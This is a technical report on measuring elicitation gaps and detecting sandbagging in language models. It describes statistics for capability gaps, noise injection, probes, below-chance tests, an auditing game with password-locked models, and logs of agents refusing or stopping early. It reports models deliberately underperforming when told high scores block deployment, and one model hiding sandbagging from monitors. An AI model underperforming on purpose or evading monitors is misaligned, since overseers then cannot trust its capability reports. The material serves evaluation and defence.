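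The easy questions have shrunk the difference from 30 points to 6, though the model's ability has not changed. A small gap on an easy test is therefore poor evidence that a model is using its full ability. The log-odds difference changes less, but it still changes because the odds of an average score are not the average of the odds on each question. An evaluator can avoid this by estimating each question's difficulty along with the size of the shift. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes a family of models that can do this.

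### Ratios of time horizons and of computation

For tasks with known human completion times, the evaluator can divide the exercised time horizon by the possessed one. AISI's estimates of 2 and 14 hours at two token budgets give a ratio of one seventh. Such ratios tend to be much smaller than ratios of scores. Suppose that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by b, and that elicitation raises them by Δ at every length. The possessed horizon is then 2^(Δ/b) times the exercised one. METR's finding that 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons implies a b of about 0.5 to 0.7. With the example's Δ of 1.53, the possessed horizon would be five to seven times as long as the exercised one. The same improvement could therefore give a ratio of 0.65 for scores but less than 0.25 for horizons.

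The ratio also depends on the success rate that defines the horizon. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) recommends fixing a threshold in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the success curve crosses it. The choice of threshold affects the ratio unless elicitation shifts the whole curve evenly, which it may not do. Suppose elicitation raises the 50% horizon from one hour to four and the 80% horizon from ten minutes to two hours. The ratio is then a quarter at the 50% threshold and a twelfth at the 80% threshold. If either horizon is longer than the longest task in the test, the ratio relies partly on extrapolation.

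The evaluator can also express the gap as the factor by which computation would have to increase for the default set-up to reach the elicited score. If B is the default budget and B′ is the smallest budget at which the default set-up scores P, this factor is B′/B. In the example, a gain of 5 points per doubling would close the 30-point gap after six doublings, at 64 times the budget. A gain of 3 points per doubling would require ten doublings, or 1,024 times the budget. Small errors in the slope can thus change the result greatly, and if the default curve flattens at 70%, no amount of computation closes the gap. The evaluator therefore has to measure the curve rather than extend a straight line from two points.

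Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, defines a stricter version for comparing an old system with its replacement. It is the smallest budget at which the new system can do at least as well as the old one under every way of scoring a fixed set of tasks. Matching the average score is much easier, because the new system can do that while failing questions the old one answers correctly.

### How much the gap could vary

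A different set of 200 questions would have produced a somewhat different gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.5 points for the default score and 2.5 for the elicited one. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.5² + 2.5²), or 4.3 points.

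Since they come from the same questions, the evaluator can do better by looking at both results for each one. Suppose the model got 100 questions right both times, 70 only after elicitation, 10 only by default and 20 neither time. The standard error is then

√{[(70 + 10)/200 − 0.30²] / 200} = 0.039

or 3.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 22 to 38 points. Pairing helps only modestly here because elicitation changed the result on 80 questions. It helps more when the two set-ups mostly agree.

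For ratios, the easiest method is paired resampling. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping the two results for each question together, then recalculates the measure. They repeat both steps several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a plain average but useful for more complicated estimates, and a ratio is one. In the example, the intervals are roughly 0.56 to 0.73 for the exercised share, 0.38 to 0.62 for the chance-corrected share and 1.1 to 2.0 for the log-odds difference.

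Ratios become unstable when the denominator is small. On a harder test, the model might score 28% by default and 33% after elicitation, for a chance-corrected share of 3/8. But with 200 questions, the 95% interval for the denominator runs from 1.5 to 14.5 points. Even if the numerator were exactly 3 points, the share could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2. Here the evaluator should report the difference instead of the ratio.

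These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions covered 50 passages of text, with four questions on each, and the model tended to get all four right or all four wrong, they would provide only about 50 independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error would double. In that case, the evaluator should resample whole passages instead of single questions. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

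Some of the variation comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Wang separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of questions, and finds that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing and averaging together lower this threshold to 2–4 points. In a simple case Miller works through, four runs per question halve the variance of a score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because this can bias the score or increase the variation between questions. In a gap measurement, it would also change one of the conditions being compared.

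How much of this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Keller and colleagues, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For a claim about these 200 questions alone, only prediction noise matters. The intervals above apply to claims about the wider population, which include most claims about ability.

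### The bias from reporting the best method

Suppose the evaluator had tried eight elicitation methods on the 200 questions themselves and reported the highest score. Even if all eight would score 85% in the long run, the highest score on this test would usually be above 85% by luck. With independent errors, the highest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true value. One standard error is 2.5 points, so the bias is about 3.6 points. The average reported score would be 88.6%, the gap would grow to 33.6 points and the chance-corrected share would fall to 0.47. More questions would reduce the bias, but more runs of the same eight methods on the same questions would reduce only the part due to prediction noise.

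The errors are rarely independent, since all eight methods are tested on the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score and doesn't affect which method scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls to about 2.5 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the general formula. The bias also shrinks when the methods differ in true quality, because the choice then depends less on luck.

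In practice the bias can be much larger, because automated searches try many prompts on few questions. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. When the models used 16 questions to compare versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on new questions, and with 256 questions it was 1 to 5 points above. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts. Using 16 questions to choose a prompt, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task where the real gain was 19.2. On grade-school mathematics, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that made the model 0.9 points worse.

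The bias can reverse the sign of a gap. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tuned and default prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Reporting the winning prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it added about 1 to 3 points on average. On mathematics, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with the default prompt and 19.3% with the tuned procedure by their reference estimate, but the winning prompt's reported score was 20.8%. With prompts from a random search, this way of reporting correctly showed whether tuning had helped in only 36 of 88 cases.

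Held-out questions remove the bias because luck on one set of questions does not carry over to another. The evaluator picks a method on the tuning set, then runs both it and the default set-up on the evaluation set. The chosen method may not be the best of the eight, but its new score is right on average. The example's 85% needs no correction because the method was chosen on 600 other questions.

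Holding out questions for a final test makes the estimate less precise. If an evaluator has 200 questions and holds out 50, the standard error of the elicited score doubles to 5 points. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out questions removed the average bias from their reported gains, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. Xu and colleagues reduce this loss of precision by splitting the questions many times, choosing on one part and scoring on the other, and averaging the results.

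### Opposite gaps behind one average

Elicitation raised the average score in the example, but 10 questions went from right to wrong. Suppose 160 of the questions require calculation and 40 require recalling a fact. On calculation, the model goes from 76 correct answers (47.5%) to 144 (90%). On recall, it goes from 34 (85%) to 26 (65%), perhaps because the new prompt makes it reason further and change a correct first answer. The average gap of 30 points then combines a gap of 42.5 points on calculation with one of −20 points on recall.

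The exercised share on recall would be 1.31. A share above 1 indicates an error, because the elicitation budget includes the default prompt, so possessed capability cannot be lower than the default score. The evaluator should therefore use the new set-up for calculation and the default prompt for recall, which would give 178 correct answers, or 89%. They would have to make this choice on the tuning set. Picking the better result for each question afterwards would give 90%, but it would also count every lucky guess.

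The average also depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of real requests involved recall, the default set-up would score 77.5% and the elicited one 70%, and the gap would change sign. To describe actual use, an evaluator should weight each type of task by how often it occurs in real requests.

Two tasks can have the same average score but differ in how the model fails. NIST describes two problem sets from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables of data and one about whether an argument is logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. Results varied more from question to question on the table problems, while on the logic problems the models more often answered the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in another. Taking the best of several attempts would probably raise the score more on the logic problems, but much of that gain could be luck because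 those problems have only two possible answers.

### An inner and an outer bound

P is only a lower-bound estimate of the system's ability, but every measure so far treats it as the limit. Liu proposes to bracket the limit from both sides. The inner bound comes from what evaluators have got the system to do. It includes the results of every method that worked and of any random mixture of those methods. The outer bound comes from probes, which are rules for scoring the answers. For each probe, the evaluator looks for the best score the system can achieve. If the evaluator has found it, the system cannot score higher by that rule. Each further probe rules out more, and the limit lies between the two bounds. Liu proves that if the bounds are close together, they also predict how well the system could do under new scoring rules on the same questions.

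Applied to the example's single score, with the same allowance τ for sampling error on both sides, the proposal gives

0.85 − τ ≤ true limit ≤ 0.85 + ε + τ, where τ = √(ln(2m/α) / 2N)

Here N is the number of fresh questions (200), m is the number of probes (1), and α is the accepted chance of error (0.05). With these values, τ is about 0.096. The remaining term, ε, is how far the evaluator's best method falls short of the best possible one.

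If ε is zero, the limit lies between 75.4% and 94.6%. If an untried method would add 5 points, the upper end rises to 99.6%, and at 6 points it passes 100% and rules out nothing. The upper bound therefore depends almost entirely on ε, which the evaluator can't determine from the test results and has to assume a maximum for. The mathematics is sound, but the resulting claim about the model is only as reliable as that assumption.

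More testing may not be able to supply the missing number. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability therefore assumes that the model cooperated.

The outer bound also requires fresh questions drawn at random from the tasks the claim is about. Questions that have leaked into the training data do not qualify, nor do exam questions if the claim is about office work. Liu shows that for open-ended tasks, where practically no request occurs twice, no finite number of probes can guarantee an accurate map of what a system can do.

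Only the single-score version is practical, because a full map would take far too many probes even for the 200 questions. The map has 200 × (4 − 1), or 600, dimensions, and Liu's theorem requires about 10^1975 probes to guarantee predictions within 10 points. Fewer might be enough, but Liu also proves that in the worst case the number needed grows steeply with the precision required, with an exponent of about 300. Each probe would also have to come within about 0.006 percentage points of the system's best.

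*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a ceiling another way, by fitting a boundary to the best scores of many models at each level of training computation. Newly tested models mostly scored below it, with the main exceptions on hard mathematics. The boundary can help identify a model that scores suspiciously low for its training computation, but because it is based on observed scores, it could be too low for all models.

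*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which a clean result can lower the odds that a system is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous system would succeed on 1% of attempts and a safe one on none. The chance that the dangerous system fails 200 independent attempts in a row is 0.99^200, or about 13%. This clean result therefore cuts the odds of danger by a factor of only about 7.5, and by less if the dangerous system might deliberately underperform.

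### A model entry

A report should give the inner bound as its result and, if it gives an outer bound at all, state the ε behind it. It should also include the information that readers need to recalculate the gap in another form, and the log of elicitation changes that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, also asks which uses and settings the test represents poorly. For the 200-question example, with invented details where the example has none, an entry could look like this:

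| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, weights of 3 November 2026, served by its developer with the usual safeguards |
| Tasks | 200 four-option questions, 160 on calculation and 40 on recall; none used in tuning |
| Scoring | Match with the answer key; refusals and missing answers count as wrong; same grader for both conditions |
| Exercised capability | 55% (95% interval 48–62%) under default test conditions: plain prompt, no tools, 1,000 tokens, one run |
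| Possessed capability | 85% (80–90%), a lower-bound estimate: revised prompt, Python, 20,000 tokens, one run |
| Elicitation budget | Eight methods compared on 600 other questions; one evaluator for one week; no fine-tuning; log of all changes attached |
| Paired results | 100 right in both conditions, 70 only after elicitation, 10 only by default, 20 in neither |
| Gap | 30 points (22–38); chance-corrected share 0.50 (0.38–0.62), assuming even guesses among four options |
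| Gap by topic | Calculation 47.5% to 90%; recall 85% to 65% |
| Computation to close the gap | Not estimated; the default set-up ran at only one budget |
| Upper bound | 94.6% if no better method exists; none if a better method would add 6 points or more |
| Poorly represented | Open-ended questions, long tasks and actual use |

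## Detecting deliberate or trained underperformance in tests

The entry for Model A gives 85% as a lower-bound estimate of what the model can do. If the model was sandbagging, or concealing its ability, in both conditions, its real ability could be much higher, and the entry would not show it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) says that sandbagging can originate with a developer who wants to avoid restrictions on a capable model, or with the model itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer might also cause it by accident, for example by only suppressing a dangerous ability they were trying to delete.

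Evaluators don't know how well a model could do, so they can't just compare that with its score. They have to look for signs that a low score is not the model's best. Some signs appear in the answers alone, while detecting others requires access to the weights.

### Removing underperformance and detecting it

An evaluator removes underperformance by getting the model to do its best, whatever caused the low score. Detecting sandbagging is harder because the evaluator must also avoid flagging models that score low for other reasons. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more buffer overflows with a better scaffold, but this improvement doesn't show that it had concealed the ability.

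False alarms are a particular problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 20 models in 1,000 are sandbagging, and that a test flags 90% of the sandbagging models and 20% of the honest ones. The test will flag 18 sandbagging models and 196 honest ones, so about 92% of its alarms will be false.

Removing sandbagging may be enough for a decision about releasing one model, since the developer mainly needs to know how dangerous the model could be. But a developer who removes sandbagging without noticing it won't learn that the training process produces models that conceal abilities. Taylor and colleagues also want to use detection to check whether attempts at removal have worked.

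### Changing only the stated consequences

One way to look for strategic underperformance is to change only what the model reads about the consequences of a good score. Tice and colleagues tested Mistral Large this way on 30 grade-school mathematics problems. The instructions asked for maximum performance, but the files included a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well or, in the control condition, if it did poorly. With the note about doing too well, Mistral Large solved only two thirds of the problems. In its written reasoning for one wrong answer, the model gave the risk to its deployment as the reason for answering incorrectly.

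The control matters because any extra text can affect a score. It also matters that the note described a consequence and did not tell the model to fail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", describes an early sandbagging study in which the prompt told the model to answer questions about dangerous information incorrectly. A low score under such a prompt may only show that the model follows instructions. Consistent with this, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models with stronger instruction-following and reasoning were more susceptible to prompts that asked for a particular low score.

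To judge whether a difference is more than noise, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result changed. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 15 right only with the harmless note and 3 right only with the warning. If the choice of note made no difference, each of these 18 questions would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time.

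Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may not have believed the note. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski et al., 2026) studied this with Kimi K2.6, which was instructed to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. The model answered data-analysis questions, either on their own or with a note saying that a high score would count as a sign that it could sabotage research. It never underperformed on the plain questions, but it did on 43% of those with the note. It underperformed about 95% of the time when it accepted the note as true in its reasoning, and about 6% of the time when it expressed doubt.

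The team then fine-tuned the model on invented documents that made the note more credible. Underperformance rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero on the plain questions, so the training had not simply damaged the model's ability to analyse data. The experiment shows that the method can expose a tendency to sandbag, but it isn't evidence that Kimi K2.6 has one without the team's instructions. Haroen and colleagues also can't fully rule out, as they acknowledge, that the training changed the tendency as well as the belief.

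Underperformance also varies with the type of task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to make models more aware of being tested increased underperformance, but much less on code-writing tasks. Models sometimes stated in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code. A stated intention to underperform therefore doesn't prove that the score was lowered, and evaluators should compare scores on several types of task.

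### Scores below chance

On multiple-choice tests, a score can be too low to be due to ignorance. Someone who knows nothing and guesses on 100 questions with four options will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.33

A score of 12 is 13 below the average for random guessing, or 3.0 standard deviations. The probability of guessing 12 or fewer correctly is about one in a thousand. A model with this score probably has some information about the right answers and is using it to avoid them.

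Clinical psychologists also use below-chance scores to identify people who fake memory loss or other impairments. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that such scores are strong evidence of faking but are rare even among people who fake. A model that could score 85% and deliberately scores 40% has concealed more than half of its ability and is still well above chance. The test is also harder to apply when questions have more options. With ten options, guessing gets an average of 10 out of 100 questions right, so a score three standard deviations below chance would be a single correct answer.

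The calculation also assumes that guesses are unrelated to where the right answers are. If pᵢ is the share of the model's answers at position i, and qᵢ is the share of right answers there, a model that ignores the questions can expect to score

Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that always chooses the same position will score 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the positions. But if only 12 of the 100 right answers are at A, a model that always chooses A will score 12%, whatever its ability. The evaluator should therefore put the options in random order before treating a low score as a sign of concealment.

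### What small models do when told to underperform

In April 2026, Cacioli published two studies of whether models avoid the right answers. The first tested three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. The prompt told the models to underperform deliberately and to answer as a much weaker model would. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject produced a score significantly below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

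When instructed to underperform, Qwen and Phi still gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama changed its behaviour, but mainly by favouring options in the middle of the list. It chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% on economics and Phi's to 3.0% on psychology and economics. These are the below-chance scores the test was meant to detect. Llama stayed above chance. So Qwen and Phi could use what they knew to avoid right answers, but did not do so when told to "underperform".

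Llama's preference for E and F could have come from the order of the options in the benchmark. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by rotating the ten options of each of the 2,000 questions by a random number of places. When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

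If Llama had ignored the questions completely, it would have been right only about half the time when the answer was at E. Its higher accuracy suggests that it was still using some of its knowledge. Its preference is clear in the totals but does not predict each answer, which is also evidence against a fixed rule. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37.3% of the questions, short of the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for confirmation.

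These results show that a score above chance does not rule out underperformance. Llama's accuracy in the second study fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, but the lower score was still twice what guessing would give, so an evaluator relying on the below-chance test would have missed the drop. The test can miss models that underperform in ways other than identifying the right answer and avoiding it.

Cacioli proposes looking at how the answers are spread over the positions, using normalised entropy. For ten options this is

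H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 10

H equals 1 if the model chooses every answer position equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. If half the answers were at E and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine positions, H would be 0.78. Llama's H fell from 0.972 under normal instructions to 0.681 when it was instructed to underperform. This check takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model's weights or reasoning.

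How well checking answer positions would work in practice is uncertain. The pattern appeared in one small model under one very explicit prompt, and nobody has measured how often other kinds of pressure produce it in an honest model. A more capable model might choose plausible wrong answers by their content, which would leave the positions looking normal. The below-chance test might then become useful again, but only if the model avoided enough right answers to score below chance.

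### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that does not depend on the type of question. They added random numbers to a model's weights, gradually increased their size, and measured the score at each step. Random changes should rarely improve an honest model. In a sandbagging model, they may disrupt whatever is causing the underperformance before they do much damage to the ability itself. The measure is the improvement ratio,

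φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. A full test used five series of 100 noise levels each.

Across models with roughly 4 to 120 billion parameters, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for underperforming ones. Most of the underperforming models had been prompted to get answers wrong, but two were password-locked, with ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. When Mistral Large was given the note about deployment, two of the noisy versions solved all 30 problems, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

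Because m is the best of about 500 scores, luck alone will push the ratio above 1 even for an honest model, just as reporting the best of several elicitation methods exaggerates a gap. The starting score also limits how high the ratio can go. A model that scores 9% can improve tenfold, while one that scores 80% cannot have a ratio above 1.25, so a capable model that conceals only a little would be hard to spot.

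Later results were less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues tried the method on two models that they had trained to imitate a weaker one. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, compared with about 2 for models prompted to sandbag. Noise also improved the same models when they were not sandbagging. The method appears to work when underperformance comes from a prompt, but much less well when a model has been trained to imitate a weaker one. Tice and colleagues had warned that their results might not extend to sandbagging that arises in ordinary training.

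### Reading the model's internal activity

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can look for differences between honest and deceptive answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, which scores each internal state by taking a weighted sum of its values. Researchers record the model's activity while it follows instructions to be honest or dishonest, and choose the weights that best separate the two. They then use those weights to score its activity during a test.

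*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports success with a similar method. It was tested on a version of Google's Gemma-2 that gave almost random answers to multiple-choice questions unless a trigger was present. The method flagged highly unusual internal activity on ordinary multiple-choice questions, without anyone reading the answers. Evaluators can use this to decide what to investigate, although unusual activity could also have an innocent cause.

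Probes have been less dependable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites findings that their performance varies between models and that they carry over poorly from one type of deception to another. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed the internal activity of eleven password-locked models to match what it would be in an honest answer. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance without training the weights, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right change. The right change depended on whether the underperformance came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which may explain why probes are less dependable.

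Le and colleagues' method removes underperformance more than it detects it. It also requires examples of the model behaving honestly. With a password-locked model, researchers can get these by entering the password, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model may not know which of its answers, if any, are honest.

### An auditing game with five models

In December 2025, AISI published an experiment with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI that tested many of these methods. Taylor and colleagues split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to find out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the other four models.

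Both sandbagging models were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the small model. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given them features likely to arouse suspicion. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

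| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; the small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, it recommended only Cedar for deployment. The percentages the team gave may be more extreme than its real beliefs, because to win it had to give at least 90% for a sandbagging model and no more than 50% for an honest one.

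The blue team had done better in an earlier practice round, catching one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours with no false alarms. The honest models in that round had no distracting habits, and the model the team caught had learned from instructions to underperform, which led to obviously intentional mistakes.

### Why honest models looked guilty

Reading transcripts both missed deliberate underperformance and raised false suspicions. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which closely resembled those of the small model it imitated. An AI system that the team used to analyse transcripts flagged Baobab's mistakes as apparently deliberate. It treated the model's 49.9% accuracy as a possible sign of deliberate calibration, because that was so close to half. Yew was the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team expected more from a model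 of its apparent size and found its repeated errors suspicious. Developers run similar reviews of their own tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's check of 1,000 transcripts.

Most of the team's wrong answers in the first phase came from trying different prompts. The team expected a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one when the prompt changed. But different honest models improved with different prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and some improved more than Cedar did.

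The probes would have helped the blue team more if it had trusted them. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and a later analysis found that they were lower when the red team entered the password. However, the odd phrasing of Baobab and Oak also triggered the probes, and on Oak they could not distinguish sandbagging from normal performance. Maple looked suspicious only because the blue team had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations.

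Questioning a model directly is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested a range of models with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, an honest model, falsely confessed on three of them and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three honest models from other families made no false confessions. Cedar denied that a password changed its performance, although it did.

### A jump after a single demonstration

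Training was the most effective method in the game. For each test, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, always above the level it reached with the password. A jump after so little training suggests that the ability was already there.

The team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have been enough to identify it as sandbagging. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points on that test. A single demonstration therefore recovered all of the hidden performance in both sandbagging models, but Oak's gain greatly overstated how much it had been hiding.

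Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached almost 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to repeat the winning moves. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which exaggerates the gain for any model. A gain of 35 points stands out against gains of 10, but a model hiding only 13 points might be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

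Comparing gains across tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak. Training Cedar on one science question also improved its play at tic-tac-toe and its results on the hacking challenges, which is consistent with broad sandbagging. But Llama-3.1-8B also improved on tasks it had not trained on, so this pattern does not prove sandbagging. Training Oak on demonstrations from other tasks did not improve its results on the hacking challenges. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either, although it had worked in some earlier studies.

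According to Taylor and colleagues, the blue team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew with more time. That would have made four of the five correct, with Baobab still a likely false alarm. But they reached this conclusion after learning which models were sandbagging, and that knowledge makes choosing the right test much easier.

### What the game leaves open

The most important limitation is that the red team trained the models to conceal their abilities. Cedar and Oak did not have to work out when or how to underperform, so their written reasoning contained no plan for an evaluator to find. A developer who wanted to deceive evaluators might produce models like these. A model that began to sandbag on its own might have to reason about it first, which would make the sandbagging easier to detect, or it might resist attempts to bring out its ability, which would make it harder to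 detect.

Recent evidence makes it less safe to rely on written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform on tests without being detected by the company's monitors when it was instructed to evade them. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's fuller report as saying that, if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". These tests measured what the model could do when instructed. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, but a developer that could not catch covert sandbagging would struggle to rule it out.

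The success of training may not carry over to other sandbagging models either. Password-locked models could be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons, and both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original. The game included only ten models, counting the practice round, and one blue team, so it can't provide a general error rate for any method. The red team was not allowed to train its models against tools that read internal activity, so probes may have performed better than they would against a more determined opponent.

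For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on examples of the test tasks to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. The evaluator can then use the higher score as the estimate of possessed capability and treat the size of the jump as a reason to investigate further. Such training is harder for open-ended work such as research, where nobody may be able to write a good example answer. Reinforcement learning is an alternative if people can still judge the results reliably. Otherwise, the evaluator has to hope that training on other tasks will carry over, which it did not for Oak.

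## Finding unused abilities and permissions in the logs of AI agents

In the auditing game, transcripts did not reliably show which models the red team had trained to hide an ability. Most unused ability has more ordinary causes, though, and many of them are visible in a log. If an agent apologises and stops, or keeps calling a program that isn't installed, something other than a lack of ability may have held it back. But one round of testing can produce thousands of transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long, so evaluators need a systematic way to read them.

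*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure based on the working habits of several testing organisations. To look for unused ability, the evaluator chooses the relevant signs, reads some transcripts by hand, labels a larger sample automatically and checks the labels. The evaluator then reruns the same tasks with one constraint changed to see whether a sign indicates unused ability.

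### Six signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | What appears in the log | Innocent explanation | What to change in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The agent calls the task impossible or asks the user for help | It had tried everything it could | Add an instruction to keep working |
| Unspent budget | A failed run ends with most of its tokens left | It had no more ideas | Ask for new attempts until the tokens run out |
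| Tools never called | The agent guesses at something a tool could have told it | The tool would not have helped | Explain in the prompt what the tool does |
| Refusal | An apology, a policy warning or work on some other task | It would have failed anyway | Use a version of the model that rarely refuses |
| Abandoned correct approach | The agent starts on a known solution, then switches | It reached a step it could not do | Restart several times from just before the switch |
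| Broken tools | "Command not found", timeouts, cut-off output | It called the tool wrongly | Repair the tool |

An abandoned approach is the hardest sign to label, because the labeller has to know the solution. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a written solution to the log and asking an AI model to find where the agent departed from it. This can mislead when a task has several solutions, since the agent may have switched from one good approach to another.

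The log also has to cover the whole deployed system. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 classified some science questions as risky and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. A separate log event recorded the switch, but the response did not mention it. Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered alone, but much lower where testers counted refusals as failures. Someone who read only the responses could have mistaken the effect of this safeguard for a lack of ability.

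### Labelling a sample and checking the labels

Reading only failed runs, or only short ones, gives a distorted picture. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling transcripts across lengths and scores, with extra ones from runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. An evaluator who oversamples rare cases has to give them less weight when estimating how common a sign is.

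Their own example began with an unexpectedly low score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Some transcripts showed the agent declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "not able" found a few more cases but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. The team therefore had an AI model read whole transcripts and assign one of four labels:

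- no refusal, where the agent makes a real attempt;
- partial refusal, where it objects but still makes progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so;
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task.

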